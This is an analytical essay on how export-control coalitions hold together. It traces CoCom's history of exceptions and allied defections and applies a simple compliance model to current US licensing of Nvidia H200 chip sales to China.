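Exceptions can hold a coalition together. A control that allows no relief puts growing pressure on members until one of them breaks it, and exceptions reduce that pressure. The Biden administration let TSMC and the Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung keep sending restricted technology to their factories in China, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that it put the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. CoCom made a similar bargain in 1954, when it cut its lists from 474 items to 252 and American officials tacitly obtained better enforcement of the remaining controls in return, according to Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988). A later National Academies panel wanted CoCom to go further and approve sales of many dual-use goods whenever the buyer accepted end-use conditions that members could verify.

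In the model, this kind of relief lowers q a little and S, the ally's lost sales, a lot. An ally with B = 10, S = 4 and q = 0.35 is about to defect because qB is 3.5, less than S. A waiver that cuts its lost sales to 2 and lowers q to 0.25 keeps it cooperating, because qB is then 2.5, more than S.

The H200 licences also lower q, but the relief goes to Nvidia and AMD, and the ally's S does not change. This is the main weakness of the safety-valve defence as applied to paid exceptions. Its defenders reply that the leader's own industry needs a valve too. In 1982, according to Martin's article, American firms lobbied heavily against the sanctions on the Soviet pipeline, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. If letting Nvidia sell an older chip preserves political support for the rest of the American controls, allies may be better off than under a stricter policy that collapsed.

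The United States can also hold the coalition together by coercion. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to its controls only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background", by which he meant extraterritorial controls. If this pressure, P in the model, secured Dutch compliance from the start, it hardly matters what the United States sells. The ally in the model complies even at q = 0 if P is at least 4, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to raise P.

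Penalties do not always secure compliance. The Reagan administration failed to coerce its allies into abandoning the Soviet pipeline because it badly underestimated their commitment to the project, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. The National Academies panel of the 1980s found that foreign businesses often ignored American re-export rules, especially when a product contained little American technology. Even penalties that work may weaken later threats, because firms can remove the American parts that give Washington leverage over them. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as restrictions encouraged foreign firms to design out American technology.

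Some allies may need neither relief nor threats, because they fear the target themselves. In CoCom's early years the State Department opposed coercing Western Europe, and its view prevailed. The Korean War then made the Europeans more receptive to economic warfare by raising their fear of a Soviet attack. The National Academies panel attributed CoCom's recovery in the 1980s, despite a recession and a string of trade disputes, to a shared belief in the Soviet military threat. In the model, allies with such fears have a high B. An ally with B = 20 complies at q = 0.3 without any penalty, because 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is more than 4.

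Allies do not all feel this kind of fear equally today. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and is building up its forces. The Netherlands lies far from the region and faces no direct threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan are close enough to be afraid, but they also worry about provoking Beijing. Fear can therefore weaken support for the controls as well as strengthen it, because China can punish a country that joins. China supplies most of the world's critical minerals and has restricted their export before, whereas the Soviet Union had little to withhold. The expected loss from retaliation is added to S in the inequality. If that loss is 2, the ally with B = 10 needs q to be at least 0.6 instead of 0.4.

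ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes the most encouraging precedent for Washington, a period when the United States kept its allies' agreement despite repeated shifts in its own China policy. The essay credits the allies' trust in American security guarantees, the legitimacy of the era's institutions and China's economic weakness. Those institutions are gone, and China is no longer economically weak. Trust in the guarantees may still be enough, though the essay contrasts that period with a present "fraying of alliances".

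### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about allied conduct after the H20 deal of August 2025, and especially after the H200 announcement that December.

| Account | What allied governments should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid exceptions weaken cooperation | Refuse new controls, license more sales or enforce less, and cite American sales as a reason; the least threatened allies move first | Allies keep enforcing as before with no new American pressure |
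| Exceptions are a safety valve | Keep enforcing, and seek relief for their own firms by agreement | Allies loosen controls without asking, or after receiving relief |
| Coercion holds the coalition | Tighten when Washington threatens and loosen when the threat recedes, whatever Washington sells | Allies loosen in the face of a believable threat, or tighten without one |
| Fear of China holds it | Respond to Chinese actions, with Japan firmer than the Netherlands | Japan loosens after the American sales, with no change in Chinese behaviour |

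Steady allied compliance would not by itself show that the sales had done no harm. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.3 while P rises from 0 to 1, the ally in the model complies before and after, but the leader now needs a threat to get what it used to get without one. Evidence that Washington has had to press harder for allied controls since 2025 would therefore favour the first account, unless it was also asking for more.

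Allies' complaints are weak evidence of reduced cooperation, since a government that dislikes a control will use any available argument against it. Licensing decisions, inspections and prosecutions are better evidence. The National Academies panel made a similar point about CoCom, where removing an item from the list required unanimity. One objection could leave the other members giving "lip service" to a control they no longer believed in, which they might then undermine by enforcing it badly. An ally that has lost faith in the equipment controls may likewise keep them in law but stop checking where the machines go.

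## What happened when the United States was the largest user of exceptions in CoCom?

In the 1970s the United States asked CoCom for more exceptions than any other member, while pressing the others to keep the embargo strict. Allied officials complained of hypocrisy, and many suspected Washington of using the rules to help American firms. But none of their governments left the committee, and when the United States stopped seeking exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union in 1980, it persuaded them to do the same.

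### A committee without a treaty

CoCom grew out of private talks between the United States, Britain and France, and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By the late 1980s its seventeen members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The founders signed no treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did research for Congress, explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that members had no legal duty to carry out the committee's decisions, and that the committee could not punish them for ignoring one. According to Raanan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991), members wrote down their procedures only as footnotes to the control lists.

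Governments preferred this informality. German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly. William Root, who had just resigned as head of the State Department's East-West trade office, similarly warned the Senate that merely seeking a treaty could cause the committee to lose several members, because their parliaments would severely criticise the embargo (Root 1983, *U.S./European Economic Relations*).

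The members agreed on three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three groups of items. Members embargoed the first group, limited how much they sold of the second, and could sell the third if they monitored how the buyer used it and reported the sale. The embargoed group shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976.

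A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If officials supported the sale, they asked CoCom for an exception, which permitted that one sale and left the item on the list. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider these requests, and any member could block one. They had 18 days to decide, with an automatic two-week extension and further weeks if the requesting government agreed to wait.

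A government could still override a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments settled awkward cases directly with one another instead of taking them to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Members could also license some less advanced versions of listed goods at their own discretion, which the National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) described as unilateral export control in practice. Exception figures therefore leave out some trade that members allowed.

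A French request to sell China a computer shows how the process worked. CDC France, the French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data, wanted to supply a Cyber 172 for analysing seismic surveys of offshore oilfields. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, a history based on archives in five countries, traces what happened next:

1. In May 1975 CDC France applied for an American licence through its parent company, because the computer contained American technology.
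2. The United States withheld its decision. Officials wanted to know that the Chinese military would not use the machine, and China refused on-site inspections.
3. In September 1975 the French government pressed Washington for an answer.
4. In 1976 Control Data offered to keep a technician at the site for eighteen months. The Chinese importer agreed in principle, but would not give the technician unrestricted access.
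5. On 20 October 1976 the Commerce Department approved the licence, and the American delegate in Paris withdrew his objection to the French request.

France needed American consent under both American law and CoCom's rules, and waited 17 months for it. China did not receive the computer until September 1979.

### Who asked for exceptions, and who refused them

In CoCom's early years, exceptions mainly helped the allies. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states risked losing American aid. The president could waive the penalty, and CoCom's approval of a sale gave him grounds to do so. By the early 1970s the United States had little aid left to withhold, and it requested the most exceptions.

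Approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. OTA's 1979 study gives the number of approvals from 1971:

| Period | All approved exceptions | American | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 4,423 | 2,178 | 49% |
| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 49% |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 | 43% |
| 1978 | 1,035 | 500 | 48% |

One of OTA's tables gives 886 approvals for 1977 and another gives 836. Only 836 is consistent with that year's stated total of 1,087, which also includes 31 refusals, 44 withdrawals and 176 pending cases.

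The American share of exceptions could be much smaller by value than by number. In 1977 American exceptions were worth about $55 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The average American exception was worth about $154,000, less than half the average for the other members.

Much of the American demand for exceptions came from computer sales. OTA reported that computers made up 63 per cent of the value of exceptions in 1977. Its dollar figures, $168 million out of $214 million, work out to 79 per cent, so the two tables may not count quite the same sales. Computers were the majority on either figure, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. Countries with few advanced computers to sell had less reason to request exceptions.

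According to Raanan, the exceptions approved from 1971 to 1975 came to $590 million, less than 1 per cent of the $86 billion in goods that members exported to the controlled countries. Most of the exceptions covered low-performance computers for clearly civilian uses, and exporters never used some of the approvals.

CoCom refused 31 exception requests in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. That year, CoCom refused about 6 per cent of the allied requests it decided and none of the American ones. From 1975 to 1977 it refused 89 requests, none of them American by OTA's count.

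This was partly because American officials screened their own exporters first. Five departments reviewed each case, with advice from the CIA, and many weak requests probably never reached CoCom in Paris. In September 1975, for example, the United States refused to let Burroughs sell China a B-7700, a computer about as sophisticated as the Cyber 172 it later allowed France to export. The allies also rarely used their vetoes. But allied exporters could see only that American requests were approved and that the United States blocked requests from other countries.

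Some withdrawals may reflect further American objections. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. American requests made up only $1 million of the withdrawn total. OTA does not explain the withdrawals. Some of the deals may have fallen through, but a government that expected an American veto had reason to withdraw its request first.

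The United States also missed the deadlines more often than any other member. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests that other members submitted in 1977. They found that American officials reserved their opinion on more cases, and for longer, than other members did, and that some officials did not know the deadlines existed.

### Commercial advantage or stricter compliance?

Allied officials often attributed this record to commercial rivalry. French officials complained to OTA that CoCom members objected to sales of technology they did not yet have, then dropped their objections once they could sell it themselves. They also thought that American companies gained when Washington delayed French exports containing American parts. Others believed that the United States held up its own firms' licences until foreign competitors gave up, then approved the licences.

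The disputes behind these suspicions do not support them very well. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he reversed the decision in April 1979. Critics cited the case as evidence of commercial motives, but a French firm eventually won the contract.

Another dispute concerned a $600 million nuclear power plant that a West German company planned to build at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in January 1975 because the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections. West Germany abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many suspected that the United States had been protecting Westinghouse, which reportedly also wanted to sell reactors to the Soviet Union. But if CoCom had blocked the German reactor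 over inspections, Westinghouse would have found it harder to sell one later.

American executives, by contrast, complained that other governments interpreted the lists loosely and that their competitors evaded the controls, although OTA found their evidence mostly anecdotal. They took the large number of American requests as evidence that American firms asked permission for sales that others made without asking.

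The National Academies panel that reported in 1987 found the same disagreement. It said that by then the United States had consistently submitted a majority of the requests, first for the Soviet Union and later for China. The earlier figures put the American share a little below half. The panel looked for evidence of unfair advantage, especially on visits to Europe and Asia, where people had the most reason to report abuse, and found none.

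This finding is evidence against a deliberate policy of favouring American firms, but it cannot rule out favouritism in particular cases. The panel was American, and CoCom had no computerised record of past decisions for comparing similar American and foreign requests, though the panel recommended creating one. The panel also noted that smaller governments relied on their own industries for technical advice about other countries' requests, which led to suspicions that they were passing on commercial secrets. CoCom's secrecy protected it from hostile parliaments, but it also made it hard for honest members to prove they were acting honestly.

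### Afghanistan and the tilt towards China

The allies had reason to expect trouble over China. During the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a policy they called the "China differential". They ended it in 1957 but introduced a narrower version in 1969, covering 42 items. By March 1975 it covered only computers.

In 1979 German officials warned OTA that CoCom might disintegrate if members began treating China more leniently than other communist countries, and they thought it could survive only if it treated them all alike. French officials agreed that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was meant to protect. Neither government opposed selling to China in principle, and West Germany had itself asked for an exception in November 1978 to supply Siemens computers to Chinese universities.

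The United States was already moving towards special treatment for China. In February 1979 the State Department adopted a policy that allies wanting to sell sensitive goods to China should raise the sales with Washington "bilaterally at the highest political level", without discussing special arrangements in CoCom or NATO. Gong found that Japanese officials lamented that the United States and Britain were putting diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures. Japan decided to accept this calmly while appealing to others to follow the rules.

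The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed policy towards both communist powers. The Carter administration persuaded the other members to adopt a no-exceptions policy for the Soviet Union. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991), they agreed not to propose any exceptions while the occupation lasted. The policy applied only to goods that needed the committee's approval, so members could still license less advanced items themselves. Root testified in October 1983 that there had been virtually no such exceptions in four years.

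Members went further in January 1982, at their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. According to press reports cited in OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), they agreed to hold back exception requests for the whole Soviet bloc until they had finished reviewing the control list.

The United States proposed the opposite for China, asking CoCom in March 1980 to treat Chinese requests more favourably. Norway and the Netherlands quickly endorsed the idea. France wanted more discussion and used the occasion to seek approval of three sales to China that the United States had been holding up, then accepted the proposal. Japan asked for careful safeguards, while Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country get the same treatment. In February 1985 the members approved faster processing of exception requests for China.

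CoCom did not break up, though the German officials had feared it would. Soviet conduct had given its members a reason to distinguish between the Soviet Union and China, which they had lacked a year earlier. The new treatment of China also helped their exporters. In May 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve both a Hitachi computer and an equally advanced IBM model for China. The members had also settled the change together, which answered the Japanese complaint about procedure. If the United States had kept arranging sales privately with individual allies, the German warning might have proved more accurate.

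### Did the exceptions weaken the committee?

Some evidence suggests that American exceptions weakened allied commitment to CoCom's controls. Allied officials cited American requests for exceptions when they accused Washington of hypocrisy, and Gong concludes that by the late 1970s frequent exceptions for China had made the control system "hollow". Mastanduno's theory that the leader's conduct sets an example also fits the 1970s, when both American and allied exceptions became common.

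The order of events fits his theory less well. At CoCom meetings in the autumn of 1968, Britain proposed looser controls on civilian computers, and Japan had already told Washington that it would not accept tighter ones for China. The American delegate wanted to send China no computers at all. When President Nixon relaxed American rules a few years later, he did so partly to placate these allies and to let American firms catch up with their competitors. At least in the Chinese market, the allies were not following an American example when they resisted strict controls.

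The yearly figures also do not show allies copying the United States. From 1971 to 1975, CoCom approved an average of 436 exceptions a year for the United States and 449 for the other members combined. In 1977 the American number fell by 17 per cent from the year before, to 358, while the others' rose by 6 per cent, to 478. A few years of figures cannot rule out copying, because allies might have taken longer to follow the American example. But détente and the growing demand for computers would have raised both numbers even without copying.

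The allies had other grievances. German officials complained most often to OTA about slow re-export licences and abrupt changes in American policy. Root said that the allies generally resisted "on-again, off-again" sanctions meant to punish Soviet behaviour, but that they had cooperated reasonably well on security controls for 34 years. He had resigned in a dispute with the Defense Department and was urging senators to drop measures that would penalise allies, so he had reason to present them favourably. But his account agrees with OTA's 1979 judgement that the committee had worked reasonably well, and with the National Academies panel's finding that it had become more reliable by 1987.

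The exceptions of the 1970s probably damaged trust in American motives more than they damaged the embargo. This conclusion is uncertain because the records cover only requests that governments submitted. A government that had lost faith in the rules could sell without asking for permission, and those sales would not appear in the records.

The recovery of the 1980s does not settle the question either. The United States had been receiving nearly half of all exceptions, so it probably gave up more approvals for Soviet customers than any other member. If Martin is right that allies respond to the costs a leader bears, this sacrifice should have helped. But the invasion of Afghanistan also alarmed the allies, and Root credited Soviet behaviour with keeping them committed. The invasion and the sacrifice came within months of each other, so the history cannot show how much the sacrifice mattered.

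### Where the comparison with today fails

The United States charged nothing for a CoCom exception, so any direct gain from favouring its own exporters went to companies such as IBM, not to the American treasury. Allies still grew more suspicious, but the CoCom record cannot show how they would have reacted to a government that took 25 per cent of the sales.

CoCom's members could also veto one another's exports when these needed the committee's approval, as the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* describes. Under those rules, a Dutch or Japanese delegate could have blocked the sale of an embargoed chip to Tencent, or agreed to it in return for American consent to a sale of Dutch machines.

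Allies used their power over American exports. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let IBM sell a computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that the request should come from Tokyo, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine and the machine's main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany supported Japan. The United States gave way and withdrew its request in September. The Japanese government then submitted its own request for the same sale, and CoCom approved it.

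No ally can veto an H200 licence, because the chip control is American and not a shared rule. A CoCom exception changed an embargo that every member had agreed to enforce, and in that respect it could undermine cooperation more than an H200 licence can. But CoCom members could refuse American requests they disliked, and consenting to the others made them partly responsible for those exceptions, whereas today's allies share no responsibility for H200 licences.

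The sales now on offer are also much larger. In 1977, exceptions for all CoCom members totaled $214 million, or about $1.1 billion in today's prices, which are roughly five times as high. The 580,000 H200s that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 would sell for $17.4 billion at the assumed price of $30,000 each.

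## When did allies break with CoCom controls, and what prompted them?

Allies openly went against American wishes on trade with communist countries in five known cases between 1957 and 1982. Each time, the United States had just refused a sale or was insisting on a restriction that the allies thought too strict. In a sixth case, in the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold banned machine tools to the Soviet Union. None of the six cases began with an American sale.

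Of the six cases, only the 1957 dispute over China and the machine-tool case involved controls that CoCom had agreed on. In the other four, the United States acted alone or through NATO, and some allies would not follow.

### A penalty that no president used

The Battle Act threatened to end American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, and that aid was large in the early 1950s. In 1949, Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion, according to OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. By 1955, aid had fallen to $2.0 billion, three quarters of it military, and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion.

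No president stopped a country's aid under the Act. Allies may have been too afraid to break the rules, or presidents may have been unwilling to punish them, and OTA could not tell how much each mattered. Under the Act's waiver, a president could continue aid simply by finding that ending it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". The Act may still have deterred some sales, because the State Department published a yearly report naming the countries, the products and their value.

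When Britain openly loosened its controls on China in 1957, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Eisenhower to use the Battle Act against allies that expanded their trade, but he did not. In the earlier model, the penalty P was high in law, but a major ally could reasonably treat it as close to zero. The threat may have worked on smaller countries that depended more on aid, but records of defection would not show this, because they leave out governments that quietly turned down sales.

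### Britain and the China list, 1957

After the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, Britain and Japan pressed for an end to the China differential, CoCom's stricter list for China. British exports were not keeping up with imports, and British firms worried that West German, French and Japanese competitors would reach the Chinese market first. Critics of the list also pointed out that the Soviet Union could buy many of the goods in the West and pass them on to China.

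By December 1955 the US National Security Council was already discussing a British decision to reduce the controls unilaterally, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*. Negotiations went on for another 18 months. In March 1957 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the British that he hoped to have a new proposal within two weeks. When the two weeks had passed, the British ambassador, Harold Caccia, reminded the State Department of this and reported that over 100 members of parliament from both sides had backed a motion deploring the embargo's damage to British exports (*Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*).

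In April 1957 the United States offered to let the other members cut the China list to the level of the list for communist Europe, though it would keep its own total embargo on China. In return, according to *Western Trade With China* (1957), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, it wanted members to follow the common list strictly and use fewer exceptions, which Britain had been using more and more. American officials had also talked of adding items to the Soviet list, which Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, said the other members would not accept.

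*Trade With China* (The Press, 1957) reported that the terms left the British government "shocked and irritated" and that London thought it "farcical" to allow goods to Russia but forbid them to China. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told parliament that Britain would use the same lists for both countries. Goods under embargo for both would stay so, and Britain would allow the rest freely, under quotas or with monitoring. Kenneth Younger, a Labour member, complained that the talks had lasted more than three years and that such rigidity "makes nonsense altogether of consultation". Lloyd expected most other CoCom members to follow Britain, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record, and CoCom members ended the differential that year.

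Britain faced almost no consequences for dropping the differential. In a *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that June, Macmillan was happy that the disagreement had not "stirred up much trouble either in Congress or in the Press". Eisenhower had told reporters that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential. Macmillan was more upset about the quotas that the United States had put on woollen cloth imports six days before Lloyd's announcement, and he reminded Eisenhower that Britain could not live without exports.

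The United States had sold nothing to China, so American sales cannot have prompted Britain to break with the controls. Britain did so because Washington was defending a list that the British government, British industry and, in private, Eisenhower thought pointless. The American offer would also have restricted the exceptions that had given British firms some relief, though it is unclear which terms London minded most. Britain gained little from breaking away. Dulles later told the National Security Council that British trade with China was still small and that Britain could no longer blame the Americans for it.

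### Pipe, computers and steel

In November 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to embargo sales of large steel pipe to the Soviet bloc, hoping to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. American officials used NATO because they knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany, over which Washington had the most influence, forced its companies to cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also sold pipe.

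OTA found that the Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded its own pipe industry in the meantime. Many Europeans suspected that American oil companies, fearing cheap Soviet oil, were behind the embargo. OTA thought the charge might be completely unfounded, but Europeans were still bringing up the episode in the late 1970s.

In 1978, President Carter refused to license a Sperry-Univac computer for TASS, intended for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. He was protesting Soviet trials of dissidents, though some people also saw a military risk. A computer industry insider warned in a press report, *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, that message-switching systems of this kind might have military uses in command and control.

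Carter was less strict about a larger deal. The JTA news agency report *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* said he would probably let Dresser Industries of Dallas go ahead with a $144 million plant for making oil-drilling bits. French officials criticised the TASS refusal even though a French company won the contract as a result, so lost sales were not the allies' only complaint.

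After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter suspended grain sales to the Soviet Union and held back new licences for dual-use goods, according to Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. The American steelmaker Armco had been due to build a speciality steel plant at Novolipetsk, south of Moscow, but the French firm Creusot-Loire took over the contract in 1980.

France did not abandon CoCom over this. In the same year it accepted the no-exceptions policy for the Soviet Union, so it was willing to hold back strategic goods while a French company took a contract that American sanctions had made available. The CIA's *Soviet Efforts to Modernize Steel Production* describes a consortium from Japan, West Germany, France, Austria and the Soviet Union that was building a separate sheet-rolling mill at Novolipetsk. Armco lost its contract because of the sanctions, but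 Western steelmaking equipment still reached the city.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

On 30 December 1981, after the Polish government had imposed martial law, the United States stopped licensing exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Until that year, the United States had encouraged Soviet energy exports, as Raanan notes. West European companies had already signed contracts to supply a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and they kept working despite American requests to stop. In June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign firms using American designs under licence.

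On 24 July Italy's foreign minister, Emilio Colombo, announced that Italy would honour all its signed pipeline contracts. One of his coalition partners accused him of ending a "pause for reflection" without consulting the other parties. The next day Colombo explained that he had meant only the equipment supply contracts, not the contract to buy gas, according to the US Embassy in Rome (*Italy and the Siberian Gas Pipeline*, 1982). His government was still divided over buying Soviet gas, but he would not let Washington cancel Italian companies' orders. The Reagan administration lifted the embargo in November.

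The pipeline dispute comes closest to supporting the claim that a leader's own sales drive its allies away. Reagan had ended Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, so American farmers were selling wheat to the Soviet Union while he told European factories to stop making pipeline equipment. European governments complained about this. Some European officials had already told OTA in the late 1970s that a wheat embargo would hurt the Soviet Union more than a technology embargo, because the Soviets could always build crude equipment but could not make up for a bad harvest.

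Still, the Europeans wanted the pipeline before Reagan lifted the grain embargo, and would probably have built it even if he had kept it. The grain sales mainly gave them a good argument.

Allied governments went on cooperating in CoCom during the dispute. Their ministers met in January 1982, only weeks after the first sanctions, and called for better enforcement. The panel that studied CoCom for the National Academies thought the trouble came from using trade sanctions to punish Soviet behaviour without clearly separating them from strategic controls. It also argued that extraterritorial controls offended allies and implied that Washington did not trust them. The panel doubted that such controls worked, because if a country's own officials could not stop a suspicious sale, American officials far away were unlikely to do better.

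### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, half-owned by the Japanese electronics firm Toshiba, shipped milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied their computer controls. The best machines could move along nine axes at once, a capability the Soviet navy needed to make quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom prohibited these exports, and the sellers knew it. They falsely described the machines in their application to Japan's trade ministry as a type of lathe they were allowed to sell, and officials did not notice. The American government learned of the sale only at the end of 1986, from an employee of the trading company that had handled it.

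Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in 1987, and a court later gave them suspended prison sentences and fined the company two million yen. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties in 1988, banning Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years and barring Toshiba itself from government contracts for the same period. Congress punished these allied companies even though no president had punished an allied government under the Battle Act. Marks cites an estimate that the Pentagon might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways to track the quieter submarines.

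The companies wanted the business, and Japanese officials did a poor job of checking their application. American policy was strict at the time, since CoCom's no-exceptions policy for the Soviet Union was in force. A Norwegian police report listed French machines with Kongsberg controls sent to the same shipyard in 1975 and 1976. This fits Lind and Mastanduno's finding that French sales had influenced Toshiba Machine.

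### Sorting the cases by trigger

| Case | What the United States had just done | What happened next | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| China list, 1957 | Resisted cuts to the list and kept its own total embargo | Britain cut its controls, and others followed | American strictness |
| Oil pipe, 1962–63 | Had NATO embargo large steel pipe | Britain, Italy and Japan sold pipe anyway | American strictness |
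| TASS computer, 1978 | Refused a licence in protest at dissident trials | A French company won the contract | American strictness |
| Novolipetsk steel, 1980 | Held back licences after the invasion of Afghanistan | Creusot-Loire took Armco's contract | American strictness |
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | Extended its ban to foreign companies | Allied firms kept supplying equipment | Extraterritorial reach |
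| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1982–84 | Maintained the no-exceptions policy | Two companies sold banned machines | Greed and weak policing |

American laxity was not the main trigger in any of these six cases. In two of them, TASS and the Siberian pipeline, the United States was allowing other sales to the Soviet Union at the same time, and in the pipeline case allies cited those sales to justify their position.

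The 1982 pipeline dispute seems closer to the present situation than the CoCom exceptions of the 1970s. The United States sold wheat to the Soviet Union while trying to stop European sales of pipeline equipment, and it now licenses American chips for China while asking the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines. But wheat was not a controlled good. By licensing the H200, the United States implies that a dangerous technology is safe enough to sell, so allies might find the licences a better reason to loosen their own controls than the wheat sales were.

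The cases are also weak evidence of how allies respond to a lenient leader, because the United States was strict in all of them. The 1970s are a better test, because the United States was then the largest user of exceptions. No ally is known to have broken a control in that decade in response to a US exception.

### Defections that left no record

CoCom worked in secret, so the known cases are unlikely to be a fair sample. According to OTA, members treated evidence of one another's violations as highly sensitive, and the United States handled them, if at all, in private talks between senior diplomats. American businesspeople often mentioned a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that they said American rules would never have allowed.

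A dispute over American strictness is much more likely to become public than an ally's quiet loosening of enforcement after an American sale. When Washington refuses a licence and a French company wins the order, the American company has good reason to complain. If Washington approves a sale and an ally responds by checking its own exporters less carefully, nobody has an obvious reason to report it. Even a flagrant violation could stay hidden for years. The United States took at least two years to learn about Toshiba Machine's violation, and did so only because someone informed.

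Weak enforcement was common, so it would be hard to tell whether allies had relaxed it in response to American exceptions. The National Academies panel reported in 1987 that few CoCom members checked on buyers in other Western countries, either before or after granting a licence, although goods could easily pass through those countries to the Soviet bloc. Officials in several member countries told the panel that the control list was too long to enforce. The panel thought an overlong list encouraged officials and companies to be lax about all of it. Enforcement could therefore have weakened for reasons unrelated to American exceptions.

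Suppose American sales had caused five defections, the same number as the table lists for American strictness and overreach. If each had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The lack of known cases therefore counts only moderately against the claim. If each had a 50 per cent chance instead, the chance of seeing none would be about 3 per cent, and the lack of known cases would be much stronger evidence against it.

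### Why CoCom ended in 1994

CoCom lost its purpose when its members stopped fearing the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1990, members of a National Academies panel visited officials and companies in five West European countries. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), almost nobody they met wanted to abolish export controls, but Europeans no longer believed that the Warsaw Pact might invade. Many wanted to sell telecommunications equipment to help Mikhail Gorbachev reform the Soviet economy. British officials wanted a new control list with no more than 12 categories of technology.

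By then the United States wanted a shorter list too. On 1 May 1990, the United States proposed replacing the old lists with a core of essential items. The delegation was in Europe at the time, and the Europeans welcomed the proposal everywhere. According to Raanan, members cut the list to 78 items in June, from 124 in 1985. He predicted that CoCom would soon disappear from East–West trade, partly because American economic and technological power was declining.

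The visits also turned up a case where one exception led to demands for another. CoCom was treating China more leniently than Eastern Europe, under a policy the United States had first proposed in 1980. A group of British electronics companies argued that Eastern Europe was now no more threatening than China, and had asked the British government to give the Soviet Union and its allies the same terms. By then, though, the Soviet threat was already fading and all the members were loosening their controls.

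Europeans still resented American re-export rules in 1990. British companies told the National Academies delegation that many firms avoided working with American ones for fear that Washington would change its policy. But CoCom had survived similar complaints for decades, including the pipeline dispute, and its members dissolved it only in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996, Russia was among the founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

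## How have the regimes that followed CoCom handled exceptions sought by the United States?

The regimes that followed CoCom let each government decide on its own sales, so the United States has rarely needed permission for a sale. It did ask for an exception in 2008, to sell nuclear technology to India, and the other members of the nuclear regime agreed under heavy American pressure. China then sold Pakistan reactors that the same rules forbade, and Chinese officials cited the Indian exception to justify it. Washington also sought to change the missile regime's rules on large drones. When the other members did not agree, it reinterpreted the rules on its own in 2020. There is much less evidence that other countries copied that decision.

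### Common lists and separate decisions

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China and Taiwan are not members.

The members agree on two control lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use goods, and each promises to control everything on them. But under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), deciding whether to allow a particular sale is "the sole responsibility" of the government concerned. Governments owe each other only information about sales to non-members, and how much depends on the item:

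- For ordinary dual-use goods, a government reports its refusals in bulk twice a year.
- For sensitive goods, it reports each refusal within 60 days, and its approvals in bulk twice a year.
- For a few very sensitive goods, it also promises "extreme vigilance", which it applies by its own national criteria.

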